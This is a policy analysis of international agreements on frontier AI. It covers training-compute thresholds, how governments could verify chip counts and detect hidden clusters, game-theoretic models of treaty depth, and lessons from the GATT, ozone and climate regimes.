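*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The first model would be above the EU's threshold and the second well below it. Ansari found that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the revoked US order attaches any duty to the compute that developers or users use to run a model.

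A treaty could also try to count compute used after a model's initial training. Scher and colleagues propose a separate ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP. Running a model is much harder to control. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments would have to watch far more places. But Barnett adds that if a model needs enormous amounts of running time to become dangerous, it may need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor.

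Companies already have many tools for monitoring how customers use their models. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari assessed for governing models in use, 15 build on technology that major providers already operate commercially. But none was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, which is the party each side would worry about in an agreement between the United States and China.

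### Can governments check each other?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of a limit into three tasks: tracking new chips to their destination, making sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden, and finding hidden chips. The available methods differ in how soon they could start and how much each side would have to reveal.

| Method | Ready now? | What the inspected side gives up |
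|---|---|---|
| Chip registry: a record of where each chip goes | Mostly, for new chips | Knowledge of who owns how much hardware |
| Data-centre inspection: officials count chips and install cameras | Yes | Access to sensitive sites |
| Satellite images | Yes, for large sites | Nothing; no permission needed |
| Cloud companies' records of power use and chip-hours | Yes, if the companies cooperate | Commercial information |
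| Repeating part of a declared training run | No; needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, if security fails |
| Chip-based records: the chip reports its location or work | No; needs years of development | Little on site, but both sides must trust the chip |

Chip-based records could replace most visits by foreign officials, and some of the parts already exist. H100s have counters that track their operations, but engineers designed these for finding faults, and anyone with access to the chip's basic software can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a version that could withstand a hostile owner, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about a separate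 secure processor that owners could add to existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years.

Software can also recognise training from outside signs such as power use and network traffic. In one study it did so with 95 percent accuracy, but the users were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested it on people trying to disguise their work.

Governments could start verification immediately, without new technology, by letting inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often substitute for methods that are not ready. But each side would have to show that it had no undeclared chips anywhere, including in military data centres. Barnett thinks states may refuse to include these sites, and may even stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

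Hidden chips are the hardest problem, and lowering the threshold makes it harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is a round and somewhat generous figure.

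| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Could a satellite find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Usually, unless the owner conceals them |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | Unlikely: the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | No: they fit in a 12-metre container |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who warn that the detection limit of about 10,000 chips rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If the limit is roughly right, enforcing a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would depend on finding sites that satellites cannot pick out. A ban at 10²⁷ would be much easier to check, because 10,000 hidden chips would need about three years to reach it, but it would also permit more powerful models. So a government that cares most about safety has reason to choose a lower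 threshold than one that cares most about detecting violations, even if they agree about everything else.

### Which explanation fits the record?

The lack of an agreement has four common explanations: compute is a poor measure, governments cannot verify a limit, a limit would burden some states much more than others, and the most important governments don't want one. These explanations apply differently to a ban than to a shared notification threshold.

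Europe and California adopted compute thresholds despite doubts about the measure, probably because an error does little harm when the only consequence is paperwork. These doubts may have mattered more between governments. In May 2024 the EU and the Biden administration both had compute thresholds in their own rules, and both signed the ministers' statement at Seoul. Yet the ministers chose to work on thresholds of risk and capability instead. This is the best evidence that willing governments considered compute the wrong basis for a common rule, although they may only have wanted to avoid choosing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

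Weak verification is a strong reason not to agree to a ban, because a state that capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP while its rival secretly continued could lose a lead it might never regain. But weak verification does not adequately explain why there is no international notification threshold, since the EU's threshold works on self-reporting and an international one could start the same way. Inspectors could also begin work now, so some of what looks like a technical obstacle is reluctance to admit foreign inspectors.

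The burden of a limit at 10²⁶ FLOP would fall almost entirely on the United States and China. By Schwab and colleagues' count, not even France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere has trained a model above that level.

A cap would also burden the United States and China unequally, because it stops the leader first and lets the follower catch up to the limit. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. China might welcome a cap as a chance to catch up, or suspect that it would lock in an American advantage in chips and algorithms. The public statements from 2026 give no sign that the two sides got as far as arguing about a number.

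The remaining explanation is a lack of political will, which has the most direct evidence. President Trump revoked the American reporting threshold when he returned to office and has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged in October 2026 that Washington opposed international regulation but promised to keep seeking an agreement on AI security. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. Trump's talk of "moderate regulations" after Shenzhen suggests that his position may be softening, but he mentioned no threshold.

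American opposition is probably enough to explain why there is no shared notification threshold, because one would take little effort and little verification. Even if that opposition ended, a ban would still face the other three obstacles. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose working towards it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

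### The case for a first filter

Many researchers who criticise compute thresholds would still keep them as a first filter. Regulators would use a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, then rely on evaluations to judge whether those models are dangerous. Even a crude filter can be useful, because it spares most developers any extra work and helps regulators identify which models to examine before release. Ansari supports thresholds on these terms, as a necessary but insufficient part of regulation.

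Sara Hooker, whose critique Ansari discusses, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for compute to serve as a filter. More training compute does not always mean more risk, and a model's danger depends partly on how people use it. If she is right, some dangerous small models will go unexamined, which is a worse error than wasting some time examining a harmless large one. Better algorithms and longer running times both make it more common for the filter to miss dangerous small models.

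The EU addresses this by letting the Commission add smaller models to the category. This seems a reasonable fix, provided somebody notices the model in time. It would be harder to copy in a treaty, because states would have to let an international body single out one of their companies' models based on a judgement about its capabilities. The United States and China would be more likely to accept a fixed compute threshold, even a flawed one.

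A shared notification threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would also add little to what American developers already do. A company that trains such a model in California and sells it in Europe falls under both laws. The threshold would matter more for Chinese developers that serve mainly their home market, and for governments that currently learn about a large training run only when the developer announces the result.

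## Is there reason to expect early agreements to be easier than later ones?

Governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, compare test methods and open a channel for incidents, but they have not agreed to limit training compute. This roughly fits the idea that governments take the easy steps first. Theories of international cooperation partly support that idea, but they also give reasons why the first round might be the hardest, and why how hard a later round is depends heavily on whether governments can catch each other cheating.

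### The case that cheap steps come first

The argument starts from the premise that some steps require governments to give up much less than others. This is hard to dispute, at least for countries with frontier developers, which would lose far more from a compute limit than from sharing test methods.

The next premise is that governments take the easier steps first. They usually have reason to, since ministers want something to announce at the end of a summit and a failed negotiation is embarrassing. But an easy step is sometimes useless by itself. A government that wants large training runs to stop may see no point in an agreement only to announce them. A frightening accident could also push governments straight to a difficult step.

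The argument also assumes that the remaining steps will stay difficult, which is its weakest premise. Downs and colleagues, who are sceptical about easy progress, accept that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. A cheaper way to count chips, for example, would make a compute limit less risky to accept.

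Cooperation can also become harder over time. Downs and colleagues mention the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, which showed signs of weakening as the weapons became relatively cheaper. A compute limit could face a similar problem, since it would have to cover more companies as algorithms improve. A later agreement would then be harder because of the delay, whether or not easier agreements came before it.

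If all three premises hold, later agreements will be more burdensome to keep, but they will not necessarily take longer to negotiate or attract fewer signatories. A government may quickly sign a demanding agreement if it expects to gain enough from it.

### Why good compliance proves little

Some scholars think deeper agreements need not be harder to keep. Downs and colleagues call them the "managerial school" and count Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes among its members. Members of this school argue that states generally keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. When states fail, it is usually because the treaty is ambiguous, they lack the capacity, or social and economic changes are beyond their control. The school recommends better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. If this is right, governments could deepen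 their AI agreements round after round without stronger enforcement.

Downs and colleagues reply that governments choose what they sign. Suppose governments could pick from ten possible duties on AI but, without a threat of punishment, would comply with only the four least demanding. If they know this, they will sign only those four. Compliance will be perfect, but nobody will have learned whether they would comply with the other six.

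This selection argument shows that the record of shallow agreements is a poor guide to whether deep ones need enforcement, though it does not prove that they always do. According to Downs and colleagues, a better test is to look at a policy area whose rules have become stricter over time. In their two main examples, trade and European integration, enforcement increased as the rules became stricter.

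The AI record has the same weakness. The American and Chinese presidents met in November 2026 as planned, but both wanted the meeting, so it is weak evidence of how either government would treat a limit it had come to regret. The companies' promise at Seoul to publish safety frameworks is more informative. Some companies broke it, so it probably required something they would not have done anyway. The managerial school could answer that these companies lacked the expertise. But METR counted no framework from IBM or Samsung, and a lack of expertise is harder to believe of them than of a start-up.

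Fearon's (1998) *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* identifies a similar bias at an earlier stage. Governments that don't expect to be able to monitor or enforce an agreement have little reason to negotiate seriously. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. A list of completed agreements therefore tends to leave out the subjects on which governments most feared cheating. Fearon suggests following a whole subject over time instead of looking only at serious negotiations. For AI, that means treating the absence of an agreed compute limit as evidence, just like the summit declarations.

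### How detection limits depth

Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

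A simpler game illustrates how the time needed to detect cheating matters. Its numbers are not estimates for AI.

Two governments agree on a depth *d*. In every period, each government that complies receives *d*. A government that cheats receives an extra *d*² per period for the *n* periods it takes the other to notice. Cooperation then ends and neither receives anything more. Both governments multiply a benefit by a discount factor *D* for each period of waiting. If *D* is 0.75, a benefit in the next period is worth three quarters of the same benefit now.

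The value of complying forever is *d* + *Dd* + *D*²*d* and so on, which adds up to *d* ÷ (1 − *D*). The value of cheating is (*d* + *d*²) × (1 − *D*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *D*). Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

*d* ≤ *D*ⁿ ÷ (1 − *D*ⁿ)

Suppose an agreement has a depth of 2 and a discount factor of 0.75. Complying is worth 8. If the other side notices cheating after one period, the cheater gets 2 + 4 = 6, so it is better off complying. If detection takes two periods, the cheater gets 6 now and another 6 in the next period, worth 4.5 today, for a total of 10.5. That is more than 8, so the same government will cheat.

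The deepest agreement that both governments will keep is:

| Discount factor | Detection after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

If detecting cheating takes two periods and the discount factor is 0.75, governments can deepen their agreement from one round to the next until its depth reaches about 1.3, beyond which some government will cheat. If an early round shortens detection to one period, the limit rises to 3, and a later round can be more than twice as deep without giving any government a reason to break the agreement. The most useful early agreement may therefore be one that asks for little restraint but lets governments see what the others are doing.

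The US-China incident channel would not, on its own, do much to shorten the time needed to detect cheating, because each government would learn only what the other chose to report, and a government that was cheating would not report it. Exchanging chip records or allowing a first visit by inspectors would shorten that time more, even if the two sides had not yet agreed on any limit.

The game leaves out the possibility that a cheater may keep its lead after the other side finds out, which matters a great deal for AI. In the example with a depth of 2 and detection after one period, suppose the cheater also keeps an advantage worth 1 in every later period. That adds 3 to the value of cheating, bringing it to 9, against 8 for complying. With an advantage of that size, no depth is safe. Fast detection would then be useful only if it came before the secret training run had produced anything valuable.

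Detection is also uncertain in practice. An inspector may mistake an ordinary data centre for a hidden one, and under the game's harsh rule a single false alarm would end cooperation for good. Governments would probably choose a milder response, but it would deter less.

### Why the first round may be the hardest

Later rounds can avoid some of the transaction costs of a first round. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, define these as the costs of drafting, negotiating and safeguarding an agreement. They note that most treaties among many states create forums that make further decisions easier, and that monitoring and settling disputes in common lowers these costs.

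The OECD's members had to settle what an AI incident is before they could design a common reporting form, and the testing institutes spent three joint exercises finding out why their scores differed. Governments that want to add a duty later can reuse the form and the test methods.

The effort saved on preparation can outweigh the extra effort of a deeper commitment, at least for a while. Suppose a first round takes 10 units of effort to set up and its duties take 2, for a total of 12. If the second round needs only 1 unit of preparation, its duties can take 6 and the total is still only 7. A third round whose duties take 15 would be harder than the first. So rounds could get easier and then harder, and someone who looked at only two of them would draw the wrong conclusion about the trend.

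Early rounds may also help governments find out whom they can trust. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is trustworthy. It would gain 10 from a major agreement if the rival is trustworthy and lose 20 if not, an average loss of 2, so it refuses. The two governments then try a minor agreement, which a trustworthy rival would certainly keep and an untrustworthy one would keep half the time. If the rival keeps it, the chance that it is trustworthy rises to 75 percent (0.6 ÷ 0.8). The government would now gain 2.5 on average from the major agreement, so it signs.

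The minor agreement is a test only because an untrustworthy rival might break it. If it requires so little that any rival would keep it, the government's estimate stays at 60 percent. This is the selection argument again, and it is a serious problem for the hope that friendly declarations will gradually build trust, because a promise to meet or to praise the progress of discussions is too easy to keep.

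Lockwood and Thomas (2002) make a different argument for small steps in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*. They study a game in which two players each choose a level of cooperation and can never lower it. Each player loses from its own cooperation and gains from the other's. In the best symmetric outcome that both players will keep to, cooperation rises gradually. When the payoffs are smooth, it levels off below the level that would be best for both, however patient the players are.

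The reason is that neither player can take back what it has given. A player can punish the other only by refusing the next step, so there must always be a next step that the other player wants. A player that gave everything at once would have no way left to punish the other.

Lockwood and Thomas's result is more relevant to sharing secrets than to limiting compute, because sharing is harder to reverse. A government that explains how it found a flaw in a rival's model cannot take that knowledge back, whereas a developer can end a pause in training within a day. The result gives governments a reason to share a little at a time, but it is not evidence that the later steps are easier.

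Governments can also agree on the whole sequence in advance. *Engineering Cooperation* (Langlois and Langlois, 2001) analyses phased international agreements of this kind. For AI, a schedule might begin with declarations of large computer clusters, continue with inspections and end with a limit, and each government could stop if the other missed a step. However, the governments would have to argue about the hardest step at the start.

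### Why a long future can delay agreement

Most theorists have treated a long future as good for cooperation, because states that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose if they are caught cheating. Fearon agrees, but points out that states must first decide which agreement to keep, and that a long future can make that decision harder.

In his model, two states can choose between two agreements. Both prefer either one to no agreement, but each has a different favourite, and they hold out until one gives in. They have more reason to hold out if they expect the agreement to last, because the winner will enjoy its favourite for longer. States that care a lot about the future also have more reason to hold out, because they lose less by waiting another year.

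When the two sides do not settle at once, the average delay in years is:

*T* = *p* ÷ (*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *p*))

Here *p* is the difference in value between the two agreements, *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement. Fearon gives an example in which the preferred agreement is 20 percent better than the other (*p* is 1, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 5). If the states discount the future by 10 percent a year, the average delay is one year. By the same formula, the average delay would be two years at 5 percent and five years at 2 percent.

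The formula depends on strong assumptions. The delays it predicts are those of the model's slowest outcome, and in other outcomes one side gives in at once. The model also allows only two possible agreements. If states can offer compromises and know each other's interests, bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. If they do not know how much the other side would accept, long delays are possible again, because a state can hold out to show that it can manage without a deal.

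Governments that disagreed about a compute threshold could easily compromise on a number between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Fearon's model fits better when the question is closer to yes-or-no, such as whether foreign inspectors may enter a military data centre. He also lists other causes of delay that are unrelated to the length of the future and all present in AI, including the complexity of the subject, scientific disagreement and the time it takes to build support at home.

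His argument is more about how long an agreement will last than where it falls in a series. A first agreement that everyone expects to become permanent can be much harder to negotiate than a later one that expires in two years. This may partly explain why summit declarations are quick to write. Nobody has to hold out for better wording if the next host can drop it, as happened to the Seoul promise on thresholds.

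Making agreements temporary may not avoid the problem. Some international regimes schedule regular renegotiation, and Fearon refers to work by Koremenos on why states want this and how it affects an agreement's design. A two-year notification rule for large training runs would give the United States and China less to fight over than a permanent one, but also less reason to comply towards the end, unless they expected to renew it. If they expected to renew it on the same terms, they would again have a reason to fight over those terms.

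Under the same model, the state that loses less without an agreement is likely to get its way because it can hold out longer. It will also be less willing to keep an agreement that favours the other side. A government that thinks its companies are winning the AI race is in that position, so it may accept and keep only terms that preserve its lead. Its rival may then prefer to wait until the gap has closed.

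### Starting with the most willing states

The difficulty of later rounds may also depend on who took part in the first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, note that many international organisations start with far fewer members than they eventually hope to have. They argue that this can be a rational strategy. The most willing states agree on a demanding policy and admit others as they become willing to accept it. If everyone joins at the start, the reluctant members make the common policy less demanding.

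Suppose three countries negotiate about opening new frontier models to foreign testers before release. Country A would open up to 80 percent of its new models, B up to 60 percent and C up to 20 percent, provided the other participants keep their side of the bargain. In the 1998 paper, members vote on a common policy. In this example everyone has to consent, because a country can simply refuse to sign. The number of models that foreigners can test is then:

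| Agreement | 10 new models in each country | 10 in A, 10 in B, 80 in C |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all three: 20 percent | 6 | 20 |
| One rule for A and B only: 60 percent | 12 | 12 |
| A separate rule for each: 80, 60 and 20 percent | 16 | 30 |

A and B do better without C when the three countries are the same size, but worse when C has most of the models, which is closer to the position of the United States or China in AI. The table shows only the first round, though. If C later became willing to accept the 60 percent rule, foreigners could test 18 models if the countries are the same size and 60 if C has most of the models, more than under any other arrangement. So whether it is better to start without C depends on whether C later accepts the rule and how many models it releases untested in the meantime.

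Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that the conflict between depth and breadth comes from imposing one policy on everyone. If each country can have its own limit, admitting a reluctant country gives the others no reason to do less. The last row of the table shows a simple version of this.

In Gilligan's own model, five countries pollute a shared environment. Without an agreement, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. An agreement among all five reduces the total to about 2.2. If the four leave out the reluctant fifth, the total is about 3.5. The fifth still emits 2 units, and three of the others emit 0.33 units each instead of the 0.11 they would emit under the five-country agreement. They would have accepted larger cuts in return for even a modest one from the fifth.

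The model assumes that an agreement fails if any invited country rejects it. Without that rule, the fifth country would rather stay outside and benefit from the cleaner environment without contributing. AI agreements have mostly lacked such a rule, and at Paris the signatories went ahead without the United States and Britain. Gilligan's result shows what a broad agreement could achieve once reluctant states have joined, but not how to get them to join.

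Separate rules also don't suit every subject. A definition of an incident is useful only if every country uses it. Compute limits could differ between countries, but a government would struggle to explain at home why its rival may train larger models. Unequal evaluation duties seem much easier to defend, since some countries have far more frontier models than others.

Thompson and Verdier expect many regimes to combine a shallow common agreement with deeper deals between particular states, because either approach alone has a drawback. A state that offers everyone the same terms must make them attractive enough for the most reluctant member, which gives the others more than they needed to join. Separate deals avoid this but require many more negotiations. A hundred countries would form 4,950 pairs, and even the ten members of the testing network would form 45.

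AI testing roughly fits this pattern. The network has general guidance for all its members, while the American and British institutes tested unreleased models together. But in the theory, the separate deals go to states that would find compliance especially burdensome, whereas Britain was probably an attractive partner because it was willing and had a capable institute.

### What each account predicts for AI

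These accounts make different predictions, although several can be true at once.

| Account | Prediction for AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap steps come first | Later rounds on the same subject cost governments more | A later round asks for more but costs less, with no drop in the cost of that step since the first |
| Selection: governments sign what they would keep anyway | Compliance is good while promises are shallow; deeper promises bring violations or stronger enforcement | Governments keep a costly duty for years without any threat of punishment |
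| Detection limits depth | Strict limits follow better ways to catch cheating | Rivals keep a strict compute cap that neither can check |
| Setting up costs most | Later rounds reuse earlier work and take less time | Each round starts again from nothing |
| Gradualism when steps are irreversible | Governments share secrets in small steps and stop before sharing everything | Rivals hand over their most sensitive test results at once, or eventually share them all |
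| Fearon: a long future delays agreement | Permanent terms take longer to negotiate than temporary ones | Rivals with different preferences settle permanent terms as fast as temporary ones |
| Most willing states first | A small group adopts a strict common rule and later admits others without loosening it | The group loosens its rule to gain members, or nobody else joins |
| Gilligan: separate duties remove the conflict | Reluctant states can join without reducing what others do | Members with separate duties do less after a reluctant state joins |

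The detection account implies that better detection should make a deep agreement easier to keep in any round. So it seems reasonable to expect later rounds to be harder as long as each one requires more of governments and they gain no new ability to check each other. That expectation is much less convincing once inspections, chip records or reliable incident reports are in place.

Some observations would fit either account. If the United States and China fail to agree on a compute limit for another five years, Fearon could say that each is holding out for better terms, and Downs and colleagues could say that neither wants to take on the burden of enforcement. Or one of the governments may not want a limit.

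The issues that negotiators argue about would be better evidence. A long dispute over where to set the limit, or over which country must open its data centres first, would point to a bargaining problem. If they had broadly settled the terms but could not agree on how to detect hidden chips, the problem would be enforcement. No such dispute has surfaced, so the two governments have probably not begun to negotiate seriously about a limit.

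## What happened in earlier series of international agreements?

Governments have been making agreements on frontier AI for only three years, too short a time to show whether later rounds are harder. They have negotiated for decades about trade, the ozone layer, the climate, nuclear tests and nuclear accidents, with very different results. Controls on ozone-destroying chemicals became much stricter within five years, while the complete ban on nuclear tests that governments agreed on in 1996 is still not in force.

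### Trade: eight rounds, then a stall

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) produced the longest series, with eight rounds of negotiations over tariffs (taxes on imports) between 1947 and 1994. The table's country counts come from *The GATT years*, a history by the World Trade Organization, which replaced the GATT in 1995. The tariff cuts come from Bown and Irwin's *The GATT's Starting Point* (2015), and the Doha entry comes from Te Ara's *Trade rounds*.

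| Round | Countries | Approximate length | Average tariff cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1947 | 23 | 7 months | 26% |
| Annecy, 1949 | 13 | 5 months | 3% |
| Torquay, 1951 | 38 | 8 months | 4% |
| Geneva, 1956 | 26 | 5 months | 3% |
| Dillon, 1960–61 | 26 | 11 months | 4% |
| Kennedy, 1964–67 | 62 | 3 years | 38% |
| Tokyo, 1973–79 | 102 | 6 years | 33% |
| Uruguay, 1986–94 | 123 | 7½ years | 38% |
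| Doha, 2001– | 159 | Unfinished | None |

The first five percentages cover only American concessions, because other governments published too little. The United States probably cut more than anyone else in 1947, so the average for all members was likely below 26 percent. The 26 percent figure also excludes farm goods, and the American cut was 21 percent when they are included.

The series therefore began with a large tariff cut, almost stalled for fifteen years, and then recovered, partly because governments changed how they negotiated. They had bargained product by product in earlier rounds, but in the Kennedy Round they started from a 50 percent cut on nearly all industrial goods and negotiated exceptions afterwards. The Kennedy Round's cut was about nine times that of the Dillon Round, but the talks took more than three times as long.

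How much the first round achieved depends on where tariffs stood in 1947. Many accounts put the average at 40 percent, a figure that Bown and Irwin traced back to a World Bank report of 1987 that gave no source. They worked backwards instead. Just before the Kennedy Round the average was about 14 percent, so reversing the five earlier cuts gives:

14 ÷ (0.74 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.96) ≈ 22 percent

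From that starting point, the first round removed about 6 percentage points, the Kennedy Round 5, the Tokyo Round 3 and the Uruguay Round 2. By this measure, the later rounds cut tariffs by less than their percentages suggest. But by then tariffs were low, and negotiators had moved on to more difficult subjects such as farm trade, services and patents.

Evidence also suggests that the first tariff cuts were easy for governments to make. Historians cited by Bown and Irwin argue that many tariffs had "extra margins" that governments could remove without exposing their industries to competition, and that import quotas and currency controls still blocked trade outside North America. But the first round also made the cuts binding, set common rules and created a forum for later talks, and the average tariff doesn't measure any of these.

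A more ambitious plan from the same period failed. Over 50 countries negotiated a charter for an International Trade Organization, with rules on employment, investment and services. They agreed on a text in March 1948, but in 1950 the US government gave up on getting it through Congress. That left only the GATT, which its 23 founders had meant to be provisional.

Some international trade rules began as agreements among a limited group of countries. In the Tokyo Round, a group of mostly industrialised countries signed separate codes on subjects such as subsidies and customs valuation. The WTO notes that the Uruguay Round turned several of these codes into obligations for all members. This is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect when the most willing states go first.

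WTO members had in effect given up on the Doha Round by the end of 2015, after 14 years of negotiations. Even old commitments have become hard for them to keep. At their March 2026 conference, they failed to extend a 28-year-old ban on e-commerce tariffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) found that the conference made more progress on agreements within smaller coalitions.

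### Did more members make the trade system shallower?

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) tests whether growing membership was part of the problem. GATT members usually decided by consensus, so each new member was one more government that could block a new rule. A government that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. The WTO ended the veto over rulings but kept consensus for most decisions.

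They measured depth by results, as the extra trade between two countries when both are members. Their main sample has 681,086 observations, each covering one country's imports from another in one year between 1948 and 2012. Their model removes the influence of lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance, and of anything that affects one country's trade in a given year, such as a recession. The effect of joint membership can then vary with the number of members, *N*:

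effect on the logarithm of imports = *B*₁ + *B*₂ × ln *N*

If breadth reduces depth, membership should increase trade (a positive *B*₁), but by less as more countries join (a negative *B*₂). The estimates for the GATT were 0.33 and −0.06. GATT membership was associated with about 20 percent more trade when there were ten members. By about 1964, when there were around 60, the estimate had fallen to roughly 9 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO's effect was strongest in 1995, when it had 98 members by the study's count, and had faded by 2005, when it had about 148.

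The result is more robust for the WTO than for the GATT. When Bearce and colleagues used another common statistical method, which keeps pairs of countries that trade little or nothing, the WTO's effect still faded with size, but the GATT had no clear effect at any size. In a third version, with different data and looser controls, the GATT's effect declined but never disappeared.

*N* is also the same for every member in a given year and nearly always rises, so anything else that made membership less valuable over time could look like an effect of *N*. For example, members may have lowered their barriers to outsiders too, or the many former colonies that joined on easy terms may have had less to offer. The controls remove trends within each country, but not a trend in the value of membership.

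The study also doesn't rule out that a large organisation can deepen. The WTO had more members than the GATT, and its average effect in the main model was about twice as large, though this difference could be due to chance. Bearce and colleagues accept that the Uruguay Round deepened the system, but they attribute the round's conclusion largely to pressure from the United States and the European Community, which smaller members could hardly resist.

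### Ozone: stricter rules as substitutes appeared

In Vienna in March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. They did not agree to cut back on any of the chemicals suspected of damaging the layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

Two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol, developed countries agreed to halve their CFC consumption from its 1986 level by 1998, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. In London in 1990, they agreed to end it completely. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives the deadlines as 2000 for developed countries and 2010 for developing ones, with two other groups of chemicals on the same schedule. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments agreed to earlier deadlines.

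The science had changed quickly. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after the Vienna meeting, and measurements in 1987 linked it to chlorine from CFCs. Costs had changed too. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and chemical companies had replacements to sell. By 1990, a complete phase-out may therefore have been cheaper for industry than a 50 percent cut had seemed in 1987.

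The agreement also discouraged countries from staying outside. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members to keep factories from moving there. Developing countries received extra time and, after London, money from a special fund. The founding group was fairly small, but Gilligan notes that the 29 states and the European Community that belonged when the protocol came into force in 1989 accounted for 82 percent of world CFC consumption.

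Twenty-five years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, 197 countries had ratified it. UNEP's *MP Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone* reported that yearly production of the controlled chemicals fell from over 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes in 2010. The WMO, the UN weather agency, expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica if current policies continue.

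The next major step, controlling hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), took longer. Many companies had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Governments first proposed controlling them under the protocol in 2009 and agreed to do so in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. Developing countries had separate timetables. One group had to freeze its HFC use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 percent by 2045, while some hot countries negotiated a later start. By August 2026, 174 countries had ratified the agreement, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026).

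Detection has worked well but not perfectly. Air samples revealed illegal CFC production in eastern China in the 2010s. They also suggest that emissions of HFC-23, a by-product, are higher than countries report. This gap came up again when governments met in Kigali in November 2026 (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)).

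The ozone agreements are the clearest case of later rounds requiring more without taking longer, at least until 1992. They are still consistent with the idea that governments take cheap steps first, because a phase-out had become cheaper since the first round.

### Climate: strict targets for some, then chosen targets for all

The aim of the 1992 UN climate convention is to prevent dangerous climate change, and nearly every state has joined it. The convention set developed countries a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

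The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was stricter and narrower. It required developed countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, and each country had its own target. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The United States signed but never ratified, and the protocol took more than seven years to enter into force. Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target by a wide margin.

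The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, some by buying credits from others. But emissions in Russia and Eastern Europe had collapsed with their economies in the early 1990s, before the Kyoto negotiations. As a result, much of this compliance required no effort, as Downs and colleagues' selection argument would suggest. Governments agreed on a second set of targets in 2012, without Japan or Russia. Those targets came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

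In the 2015 Paris Agreement, almost every country promised to publish a national pledge and replace it every five years with a more ambitious one. Each government chooses its own target, and the agreement sets no penalty for missing it. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

Countries have often been late to submit their climate pledges under the Paris Agreement. Only 75 had submitted a new or updated pledge by the end of 2020, when one was due. In the next round, fewer than 20 of 195 met the deadline of 10 February 2025. The UN then asked for pledges by September, and 64 countries had submitted them by the end of that month.

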